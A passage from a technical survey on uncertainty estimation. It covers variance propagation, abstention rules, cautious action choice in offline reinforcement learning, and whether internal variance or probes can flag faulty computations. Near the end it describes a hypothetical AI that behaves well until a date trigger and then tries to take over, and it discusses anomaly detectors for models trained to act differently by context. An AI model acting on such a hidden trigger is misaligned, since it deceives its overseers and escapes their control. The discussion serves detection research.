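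| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | One pass per sample | Yes, for every unit | Moderate; usually behind ensembles |
| SWAG | Some further training | One pass per sample | Yes, for every unit | Moderate; better when combined across basins |
| Globally linearised Laplace | Curvature estimate after training | One pass and one gradient per output | One gradient per unit | Moderate; best of three methods on GPT-2 |
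| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature estimate for one layer | About one pass | None before the last layer | Mixed; failed on LLaMA |
| Distance-based (SNGP, DDU) | Special training for SNGP; density estimate for DDU | About 3 to 7 passes in the tests above | A distance for a whole layer | Good for unfamiliar inputs, weaker for ordinary errors |
| Propagation of a weight posterior | The cost of the posterior | About 1.2 passes for two uncertain blocks, 2 to 3 for a whole transformer | Yes, for every unit from the first uncertain layer on | Good on images, poor on GPT-2 |
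| GAPA | One pass over the training inputs, plus storage | About 2 to 4 passes | Yes, from the chosen layer on | Good for unfamiliar images; compared with ensembles only on small networks |

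## Using the variance to abstain or act cautiously

A variance estimate is useful in practice only if it changes what a system does. A classifier can use it to decide when to abstain, and an agent can use it to choose actions with more predictable results.

### When to answer

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, compares the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of no answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the result: the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the answer is right with probability p, the system should answer when

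1 − p < c.

The costs depend on the application. If a mistake costs $1,000 to fix and a person can check the case for $200, c is 0.2. If the check costs $5, c is 0.005, and the system should answer only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 99.5%.

For a yes-or-no question, variance propagation gives a mean m and a variance v for the logit, the score that a sigmoid turns into the probability of "yes". The formula from the section on calibration, sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)), gives the probability averaged over that spread. The table shows the results for a mean logit of 2 and an abstention penalty of 0.2.

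| Logit variance | Probability of "yes" | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Answer |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Abstain |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Abstain |

The decision changes from answering to abstaining at a variance of about 2.8. The preferred answer stays "yes" at any variance, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number never makes it negative. The mean network, which ignores the variance, would answer in all four cases.

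Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same abstention loss as an example and notes that once p exceeds 0.8, the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 is irrelevant. An error in the propagated variance therefore matters only if it moves p across the threshold. For example, if the true variance is 4 but propagation gives 1, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.22, when abstaining would have given a loss of 0.20.

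Such errors add up if they are systematic. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class.

### Coverage at strict error limits

A developer can also set an acceptable error rate and find how many questions the model can answer without exceeding it. This is a looser requirement than using the same number as the threshold in Chow's rule, because it limits the average error over all answers, and many safe answers can offset a few risky ones.

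Wieczorek and colleagues measured this for their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), which combines the moment-matched activations, the expected LayerNorm denominator and the fitted factors described earlier. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a ViT-Base for CIFAR-100, and BEiT-3 for VQAv2 and NLVR2. The first table gives the percentage of inputs each method could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 0.5%. The standard errors come from five training runs, or ten for CIFAR-100, and run times are multiples of the time for one sampled set of weights.

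| Method | Run time | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | VQAv2 | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9–1.0 | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 39.2 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 0.4 | 8.5 ± 2.7 |
| Two weight samples | 2.0 | 9.6 ± 0.5 | 43.4 ± 1.2 | 13.7 ± 0.3 | 10.7 ± 2.1 |
| Four weight samples | 4.0 | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 44.9 ± 0.7 | 15.6 ± 0.2 | 14.0 ± 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 2.0–2.6 | 10.1 ± 0.5 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 13.8 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 2.2 |
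| CVP | 2.3–2.9 | 10.8 ± 0.5 | 45.1 ± 1.2 | 17.3 ± 0.3 | 14.6 ± 2.6 |

The second table allows an error rate of 1%.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | VQAv2 | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 23.7 ± 0.2 | 52.8 ± 0.5 | 22.1 ± 0.4 | 17.1 ± 1.7 |
| Two weight samples | 22.2 ± 0.2 | 54.2 ± 0.7 | 21.8 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 1.8 |
| Four weight samples | 23.0 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 0.5 | 22.7 ± 0.3 | 21.8 ± 1.2 |
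| Li and colleagues | 23.3 ± 0.2 | 51.3 ± 0.5 | 22.1 ± 0.4 | 14.4 ± 2.2 |
| CVP | 23.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 24.6 ± 0.2 | 23.5 ± 1.0 |

CVP has the highest coverage in every column, but several of its leads could be due to chance. It clearly beats sampling with four samples at both limits only on VQAv2. Elsewhere its coverage is roughly the same, and it takes about 63 to 73% as long. Sampling was still improving between two and four samples, so a user with time for more samples might get better results from sampling than from propagation.

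The gain over the mean network is clear on CIFAR-100 and VQAv2. On NLVR2 it is clear at the 1% risk limit but uncertain at 0.5%, where both standard errors are close to three points. On ImageNet it disappears at the 1% limit. ViLT, a second model tested on VQAv2, had the largest relative gain, with coverage at 0.5% risk rising from 2.4% for the mean network to 10.8%. With four samples, coverage was 10.5%.

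Even in the best of these results, the model abstains on most questions. With CVP, BEiT-3 is right on 83.8% of the NLVR2 questions, so a perfect ranking, with every mistake at the bottom, would let it answer about 84% of them within the 0.5% error limit. It can answer only 14.6%, so it withholds about five of every six correct answers. On ImageNet, it withholds about six of every seven.

Looser limits allow far more answers, but the variance then contributes little. At an error rate of 5%, CVP answers 58.4% of the NLVR2 questions and the mean network answers 57.1%. On ImageNet, the figures are 58.6% and 58.4%.

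Coverage at risk is also slightly optimistic, because the threshold is chosen to be the best for the same data used to measure the errors. A deployed system has to fix its threshold in advance, and a strict threshold leaves few answers from which to estimate the error rate. If a developer has 1,000 labelled questions and the model answers 146 of them, a single mistake makes the measured error rate 0.7%.

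Wieczorek and colleagues also report effective reliability, a measure closer to Chow's rule. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a wrong answer loses a set number of points. With a penalty of 10, the mean network would score about −83 per 100 NLVR2 questions if it answered them all. Abstaining when its own confidence is low raises that to 28.2, and CVP raises it to 30.3, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6. Nearly all of the benefit comes from being able to abstain. The variance matters relatively more with a heavier penalty of 100, where the mean network scores 3.2 and CVP 6.0, though the standard errors are above 1.

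### Choosing actions by a lower bound

An agent that has to act can rank its options by

mean − k × standard deviation,

where k sets how cautious it is. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has an estimated value of 8 with a standard deviation of 1.

| k | Mean 10, deviation 4 | Mean 8, deviation 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | First |
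| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | First |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | Second |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Second |

The choice changes at k = 2/3. If the estimates are Gaussian, the true value has an 84% chance of exceeding the score at k = 1 and a 98% chance at k = 2, which is why the score is called a lower confidence bound.

Choosing the second, more cautious action gives up 2 points on average. If the two values are independent, the first action would turn out better about 69% of the time. There should therefore be a reason to choose the second, such as that a very low value would be disastrous or that the estimate of 10 may be too high.

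Asking a person can be a third action in the same ranking. If asking has a value of 7.5 and no uncertainty, the agent acts alone at k = 0 and asks at k = 1.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A network called the critic estimates the total future reward, or value, of taking an action in a given state. Training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the immediate reward r plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

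In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a log of past behaviour. The critic may overrate an action that the log never contains, and the agent then learns to choose it. The agent can't discover the mistake during training because it can't try the action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the usual remedy of lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. Estimates based on few visits have high variance, and repeated updates can spread their errors to other estimates.

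*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) used variance propagation to set the size of this penalty. Its method, MOMBO, has three steps.

1. An ensemble of networks, trained on the log, predicts the next state as a mean and a variance.
2. Moment matching carries both through the critic, a small ReLU network, and gives the next state's value a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The method uses the diagonal approximation.
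3. The critic trains on the target r + γμ − βγσ, where β plays the role of k.

With r = 1, γ = 0.99, μ = 100, σ = 5 and β = 2, the target is 90.1 instead of 100.

The critic's weights are fixed during this calculation, so all the variance comes from its input. The penalty reflects uncertainty about where the agent will end up, not about the critic itself. If the critic overrates a whole region of similar states by the same amount, σ stays small and the penalty does not correct the error.

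Akgül and colleagues compared MOMBO with two earlier methods on twelve datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. MOPO bases its penalty on the variance of the predicted state and does not pass that variance through the critic. MOBILE passes ten sampled states through the critic and measures the spread of the results. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The last column shows how often the penalty was at least as large as the actual error in the target, averaged over the twelve datasets.

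| Method | Final score | Average score during training | Penalty covered the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 67.6 | 57.5 | 6% |
| MOBILE | 79.8 | 67.7 | 33% |
| MOMBO | 79.5 | 70.5 | 41% |

MOMBO reached about the same final score as MOBILE but learned faster. In a harder test, where only 1% of the data came from a competent policy and the rest was random, MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9. These averages come from four repetitions, and the results varied widely between them. On one task MOMBO scored 51.5 with a standard deviation of 35.6.

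The last column is the least reassuring because the theory behind these methods guarantees good behaviour if the penalty covers the error for every state and action, and MOMBO's penalty did so less than half the time. On all twelve datasets, its penalty fell short on average, though by less than those of the other methods.

One of the paper's arguments for moment matching also seems mistaken. Akgül and colleagues show that the spread of the next state's value does not shrink even after 10,000 samples, while moment matching gives a similar mean and a much smaller variance, which they take as a sign of precision. But drawing more samples should make the estimate of the spread more exact, not shrink the spread itself, so the sampled spread is the reference. The smaller variance is more likely an underestimate, plausibly caused by the missing covariances.

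### Good and bad surprises

A standard deviation counts outcomes above the mean the same way as outcomes below it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 8 with a probability of 90% and 18 otherwise, while another gives 10 with a probability of 90% and 0 otherwise. Both have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so they get the same score for every k, although only the second risks a reward far below the mean. Methods that treat every distribution as Gaussian cannot distinguish them, because a Gaussian is symmetric.

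An alternative is to leave out the penalty and average the payoff itself over the uncertain outcome. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, do this with a critic made of bell-shaped functions, whose average under a Gaussian has an exact formula. For a single bell exp(−s²/2) and a next state with mean μ and variance v, the average is

exp(−μ²/(2(1 + v)))/√(1 + v).

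| Expected next state | Value with no uncertainty | Average value with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, at the peak | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3, away from the peak | 0.01 | 0.16 |

How uncertainty affects the value depends on the shape of the payoff. Uncertainty lowers the value when the agent expects to land on the peak, because any deviation reduces the payoff, and raises it when the agent expects to land far away, because a deviation might bring it closer to the peak.

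Sharma and Precup tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with noise added to the observations. It learned better than a version that ignored the variance, and on the pendulum it also beat versions that averaged 4 or 16 samples. About 68% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, as expected for a Gaussian. Both tasks have only a few state variables, and the number of bells needed grows quickly as the number of variables increases.

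This approach resolves the objection only if the predicted distribution is right. Adding a bonus for possible good luck is dangerous when the variance reflects ignorance about an untried action.

### Searching for errors in the estimate

An agent that picks the option it rates highest out of many tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true value of 8, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest estimate will average about 21.

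Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each action's estimated value helps, but the agent may then favour actions whose uncertainty it has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions are each worth 8, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 4. The reported deviation is correct for 950 actions but is 1 for the other 50. If the agent subtracts two reported standard deviations from each estimate, the best score averages about 12.9 among the 950 and 15.0 among the 50. The agent will usually choose one of the 50 and expect far more than 8 from it. A fidelity test on randomly chosen actions would still find about 95% of the variances correct.

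Propagated variances may be especially vulnerable to this problem. The diagonal approximation makes systematic errors that an optimiser can learn to exploit, and the formulas are easy to differentiate, so the optimiser can search for those errors efficiently. Sharma and Precup warn of a related problem in methods that avoid sampling. When an agent queries its model about actions far from the data, sampling noise no longer masks any excess optimism, which can become a consistent bias. They therefore use the model only at states and actions that the agent has recorded.

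Restricting the search is a more dependable defence than increasing k. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for actions with a high lower confidence bound, but only near those the current policy would choose. Developers can also search for the actions with the highest lower bounds before deployment and check whether those bounds are justified.

### The cost of constant caution

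A cautious agent may never find out that an unfamiliar option is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The logged data contains only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. Ensemble disagreement was about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the agent play the first one forever.

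Suppose the cautious agent and a rival each get 100 plays, and the rival tries the second machine ten times before settling on the better one. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the rival wins about 90 times, 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the rival wins about 46 times, 4 fewer than the cautious agent.

Ni and colleagues then trained agents on larger tasks without a penalty and tested the effect of adding one. They measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of 100 models disagreed, not by propagating variance. The table gives average scores on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

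| Penalty strength | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties lowered scores on average, but their effect varied widely between tasks. On two datasets from a hopping robot, a penalty roughly doubled the score, from 24.5 to 48.2 and from 54.2 to 105.8. The best cautious method from other work also averaged higher than the agent without a penalty, scoring 83.6 on D4RL and 73.3 on NeoRL. Going without a penalty worked best when the logged behaviour was poor or covered a reasonable range of situations, and worst when it was fairly good but covered a narrow range. This is as expected, because an agent has more to lose by departing from good behaviour.

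Ni and colleagues still use the uncertainty estimate. Their agents practise in simulated episodes, and each episode ends when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log. This limits how far the agents rely on their model, without making unfamiliar actions look worse than they are.

The penalty can also vary with the situation. *UNIQ* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement about the next state, so the agent is most cautious where data are scarce. This avoids needless caution about familiar actions, but it would not help with the slot machines, because the better machine is the unfamiliar one. A penalty makes most sense when a single failure is unacceptable or when the agent cannot learn by trying actions.

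### Language models and unanswerable questions

Every question in the coverage tests has a right answer, so the tests don't measure whether a language model abstains when there is none, as when a user asks for the name of a patient's sister and the notes do not mention one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested language models on unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) and found that reasoning models fail on them. Wieczorek and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that larger models alone will not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

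A weight posterior may not help much with such questions. Its variance is high when plausible settings of the weights give different answers. If training has taught the model to always give a name, every plausible setting may give one, and the settings may even agree on the same common name. The variance would then be low, even though any answer is wrong.

The transformer experiments described earlier do not test this, because they all involved classification or a fixed set of answers. The closest evidence comes from *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025), in which Di Sipio fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. He cut the number of options from five to three, placed a diagonal Laplace posterior on the final layer, and averaged about 30 weight samples.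 When the model could abstain, it was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered than the same model without the posterior.

Di Sipio used sampling, but propagation should give almost the same result here. The inputs to the final layer are exact and its weights are independent Gaussians, so the linear rule gives the variance of each score without approximation. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence that propagated variance can help a language model abstain, though the gain was small and every question had an answer.

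Di Sipio's smaller trial, with 30 general-knowledge questions, also shows how much strict error limits depend on correct labels. Its answer key gives Kyoto as the capital of Japan, so a model that confidently chose Tokyo would be marked wrong. One such label in every 200 answers would be enough to reach a 0.5% limit, even if the model made no real errors.

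## Whether variance inside the network can flag unreliable computations

The methods in the previous section mostly use the variance of an output. Variance propagation also gives a variance for each hidden unit, and a developer might hope to use these variances to find the part of a network that caused a wrong answer. Testing whether this works requires a checkable definition of "unreliable".

### Unstable, unfamiliar and misrepresenting activations

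Suppose a bird classifier has a hidden unit that should be active when a photo shows wings. The unit's activation is unstable if it would be clearly different under other weights that fit the training data about as well. It is unfamiliar if it lies outside the range that the training photos produced, either by itself or in combination with the rest of the layer. It misrepresents the photo if the unit is active when there are no wings, or inactive when there are.

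| Problem | How to test for it | Variance that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Sample weights and record the activation each time | Variance from a weight posterior, for the weights it covers |
| Unfamiliar | Compare the activation with those from training | GAPA's variance |
| Misrepresenting | Compare the activation with a label for what it should encode | None |

An activation can misrepresent its input without being unstable or unfamiliar. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a dataset where wings always appear against a blue background, so a network may treat the background as evidence of wings. A photo of an empty blue sky could then switch on the wing unit. Every plausible setting of the weights might include the same shortcut, and the layer's activations might look ordinary, so both variances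 would be low. Conversely, a photo of an unusual bird could produce unfamiliar activations even though the wing unit is right.

Variance can therefore only be an indirect sign of misrepresentation, useful if such errors are more common where variance is high. Errors in outputs often are, but testing whether the same holds for hidden units requires labels for what those units should encode.

One unit's contribution can also be very uncertain even when the network's function is not, which could mislead a developer who looks only at that unit. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that redundant units and symmetries let many different weights produce the same function. Suppose two ReLU units have identical incoming weights and both output 5, and the data require their outgoing weights to add up to 2. Weights of 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or 0 and 2 all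 fit. The first unit contributes 5, 15 or 0 to the next sum, but the total is always 10.

Raw variances are also hard to compare between units. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies the unit's variance by four. A fairer comparison would divide each variance by the unit's usual variance across inputs.

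### Concepts stored across several units

Networks often store a concept along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. The variance along a direction with coefficients uᵢ is

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢuⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ),

which depends on the covariances as well as the variances.

Take two units, h₁ and h₂, each with variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.9. Dividing their sum and difference by √2 gives both directions a length of 1, so that their variances are comparable:

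Var((h₁ + h₂)/√2) = ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9,

Var((h₁ − h₂)/√2) = ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1.

If the network stores "wings" in the sum and "long beak" in the difference, the variance for wings is 19 times as large as the variance for long beak. The per-unit variances don't show this because they are equal, and the diagonal approximation assigns a variance of 1 to both concepts. With a covariance of −0.9, the per-unit variances would be the same, but long beak would be the uncertain concept. No rule that uses only per-unit variances could distinguish these cases.

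Monte Carlo sampling or global linearisation can estimate the variance along a known direction without computing the whole covariance matrix. Searching for an unknown direction is much harder. The covariance also doesn't capture relations among three or more units, which cumulant propagation tracks.

Checking every unit separately would also produce many false alarms. ViT-Base has 12 blocks with 768 units each, or 9,216 values for every image patch. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per unit, about 92 values would be flagged on a patch where nothing is wrong.

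### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

A variance flag misses computations that are wrong but have low variance. It also gives false alarms for units with high variance that later layers ignore. Weighting each variance by the output's sensitivity to the unit helps with the false alarms. By the delta method, unit i contributes

(∂y/∂hᵢ)² Var(hᵢ)

to the variance of an output y, if the units are independent.

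| Unit | Variance | Slope of the output | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, but ignored by later layers | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Uncertain, and used by later layers | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong with low variance, and used by later layers | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0025 |

The ignored unit would rank first by raw variance. Weighting by sensitivity moves the unit that is both uncertain and influential to the top. The wrong unit still has a tiny score, even though it influences the output most, because multiplying by sensitivity cannot reveal an error that the variance does not reflect.

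Covariance also complicates the weighting. In the two-unit example, the variance is 3.8 if the output is h₁ + h₂ and 0.2 if it is h₁ − h₂, but the weighted variances of the single units add up to 2 in both cases. The difference of 1.8 comes from the two units jointly, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

Low sensitivity can be part of the fault when a network computes the right value but fails to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model chose the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a simple classifier that read the model's final-layer state still recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The weighted variance measures uncertainty in the values that later layers use, so it would not reveal that those layers are using the wrong values.

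### What the variance experiments tested

Bergna and colleagues ran the largest experiment with internal variance, using GAPA on LLaMA-3.2-3B to tell Wikipedia passages from other web text. They recorded about 12 million pre-activations on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, and took the other passages from OpenWebText. Each passage's score was the average mutual information of its next-token predictions. They removed cues that would have made the task trivial, such as WikiText's unusual spacing around punctuation.

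GAPA beat temperature scaling and last-layer Laplace when placed at layer 27, but did noticeably worse in the middle of the network.

The experiment measures how well the variance separates OpenWebText from Wikipedia, which doesn't require the model to make any mistakes. Bergna and colleagues note that OpenWebText is out-of-distribution for GAPA, whose stored activations come from Wikipedia, but most likely not for LLaMA itself. A perfect detector would flag every OpenWebText passage and no Wikipedia passage, regardless of how well LLaMA predicted them. The detection score is also computed from the output for a whole passage, so it can't identify a faulty layer or unit. A more relevant test would use only Wikipedia passages and measure whether the variance is higher where LLaMA's predictions are poor, after controlling for its ordinary confidence.

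Bergna and colleagues also applied GAPA to an image network that labels each pixel as pet, outline or background. They placed it at the narrowest point of the network, a vector of 64 numbers, and showed three photos in which the output is most uncertain where the network mislabels pixels. This comes closer to locating errors, but in the image rather than in the network. The errors may also lie mostly along the animals' outlines, in which case a map of the outlines would look just as good.

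*UAT-LITE* divides the variance caused by dropout among the network's layers. It gives the results for two reading-comprehension questions, one that the text answers and one that it does not. The figures appear to be averages per layer, because they add up to about 100% only when each is multiplied by the number of layers in its group.

| Part of the network | Share per layer, unanswerable question | Share per layer, answerable question |
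|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Layers 1–4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Layers 5–8 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Layers 9–11 | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Output | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The paper interprets the late layers as "uncertainty consolidation" for the unanswerable question and "confident reasoning" for the answerable one. But the shares never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the paper has only one example of each type. The pattern may mostly reflect the architecture and the dropout rates, which are 10% for embeddings, 20% for attention and 30% for the feed-forward layers. The shares also don't show the total variance, so an input with a hundred times as much variance could have the same profile.

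The shares also don't show which layer caused the variance, as the paper warns. If layer 3 computes a wrong value that makes layer 10 more sensitive to dropout, the decomposition assigns the extra variance to layer 10, even though the fault is in layer 3.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, also found little contrast between layers, using a different method. For five language models and 11 datasets, they converted each layer's state into a probability for the model's final prediction. This probability rose abruptly at similar layers whether the prediction was right or wrong. They also found evidence that more competent models may process uncertainty differently, so newer models might show a clearer contrast.

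### Hidden units with known meanings

Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct test. These networks first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's legs, and then choose a label from those concepts alone. Each concept has its own hidden unit, and the dataset contains the correct value. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained an ensemble of five such networks on photos of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, and measured how much the networks disagreed about each attribute. They did not use variance propagation, but their experiment also addresses whether variance inside a network can flag unreliable computations.

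The model mistook a groove-billed ani in one photo for a shiny cowbird, another dark species. The five networks gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for this photo. Replacing all five with their average reduced the uncertainty about the species by 0.18, one of the largest reductions for any single concept. Across all photos, uncertainty about the concepts had a rank correlation of 0.93 with uncertainty about the species, and uncertainty about the species had a correlation of −0.46 with being right.

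The correlation of 0.93 is less informative than it looks, because the species prediction depends only on the concepts and the final classifier was frozen. Any disagreement about the species therefore had to come from disagreement about the concepts. The correlation with errors is for species predictions. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't report whether uncertainty about a concept, such as leg colour, predicts mistakes about that concept, although they had the labels to check. That would have directly tested whether uncertainty can flag a unit that misrepresents its concept.

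They also showed that hidden units can badly misrepresent their concepts while the output stays correct. They trained networks to classify coloured shapes using ten concepts, and varied how much the training penalised errors in those concepts. They then connected one network's concept units to another network's final classifier to test whether the units still had their intended meanings.

| Weight on concept errors | Accuracy | Agreement with concept labels | Accuracy after swapping |
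|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 56.6% | 26.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 51.6% | 20.5% |

With the lowest weight, the concept units are right about half the time, no better than chance. The network still solves the task because its final classifier has adapted to whatever the units encode. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't report uncertainty for this experiment. A Gaussian posterior around one network could easily be narrow, since that network's own code works almost perfectly. The networks in an ensemble would probably disagree about the units because each learned a different code, but that wouldn't mean any network's answer was wrong.

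They then tried using this uncertainty to penalise the final classifier for being sensitive to unreliable concepts. Training one set of concept units with several classifiers had already raised the accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6%, at a weight of 0.1. The penalty raised it only to 50.5%, a small change given a standard deviation of more than 20 points. On the bird photos, the penalty lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%.

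### Probes that predict errors

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, here to predict whether the answer is wrong. Because it learns from labelled mistakes, it can in principle detect errors that have low variance. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a case where the small language model Qwen2.5-3B used 30 as the number of days in a week. The model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932. In a test with 100 examples, the probe's AUROC was 0.955. On commonsense questions, probes trained on such questions reached only 0.63 to 0.69, and probes trained on mathematics did worse. The paper describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

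A probe can predict errors without detecting a faulty computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model's state after it had read a question but before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and those trained on trivia also worked on other factual datasets. Since the model had not yet begun its answer, the probes may be detecting questions it tends to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across different questions, hidden states early in the reasoning added little to predictions based on question difficulty and other simple signals, though they could still distinguish two answers to the same question.

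Longer reasoning can make the signal harder for probes to detect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 on the same task, but nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones at predicting the model's success rate.

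In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that locating an error was harder than detecting one on difficult mathematics problems. They restarted a model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If that rate started above 10% but fell to 10% or less partway through and stayed there, they recorded the step where it fell as the failing step.

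A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models tested, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier that used only text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, scored 0.78 and 0.77. But for the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions with a failing step as at least 50% likely to be right.

No single probe located the failing step in a written solution better than a rule that predicts a late step from the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, though an average of five probes beat it in one of two training set-ups. The same problem could arise with layers or units inside a network, where a method could be good at detecting failures but no better at locating them than a guess based on where they usually occur.

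### Circuits and unfamiliar mechanisms

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP but uses only a few interpretable features at a time. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output. A classifier then used properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and the density of the connections, to predict whether the step was wrong.

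| Task | AUROC from graphs | Best other method | Best probe | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 79% |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the probes missed, but the last column shows that the classifier is far from practical as an alarm. The signs of error also differed between tasks. In exploratory tests, Zhao and colleagues corrected faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. They think the method takes too much computation for routine use.

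Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need labelled mistakes. Mark Xu of ARC explained the idea in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. It aims to identify the mechanisms behind a model's good behaviour in training and flag any later output produced by a different mechanism. In Filan's example, an AI checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well if it hasn't, and tries to take over if it has. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check always comes back negative, and the explanation for the good behaviour depends on that result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector raises an alarm without needing to predict what the AI will do next.

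Variance could easily miss this case. If every plausible setting of the weights computes the date correctly, a weight posterior gives the check a low variance. GAPA measures distance over a whole layer, so a change in one feature among thousands might barely raise that distance.

The main difficulty is false alarms. For example, a model trained before 2024 would also encounter a new value when it first saw a date in 2024. Xu argues that false alarms can be kept rare if new inputs come from the same distribution as a large set of examples known to be safe. With a million such examples, a mechanism absent from all of them should appear only about once in a million inputs. This argument doesn't hold if the distribution changes.

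In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested various anomaly detectors on models trained to behave differently in particular contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that anomaly detection may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

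### When a system optimises for an internal concept

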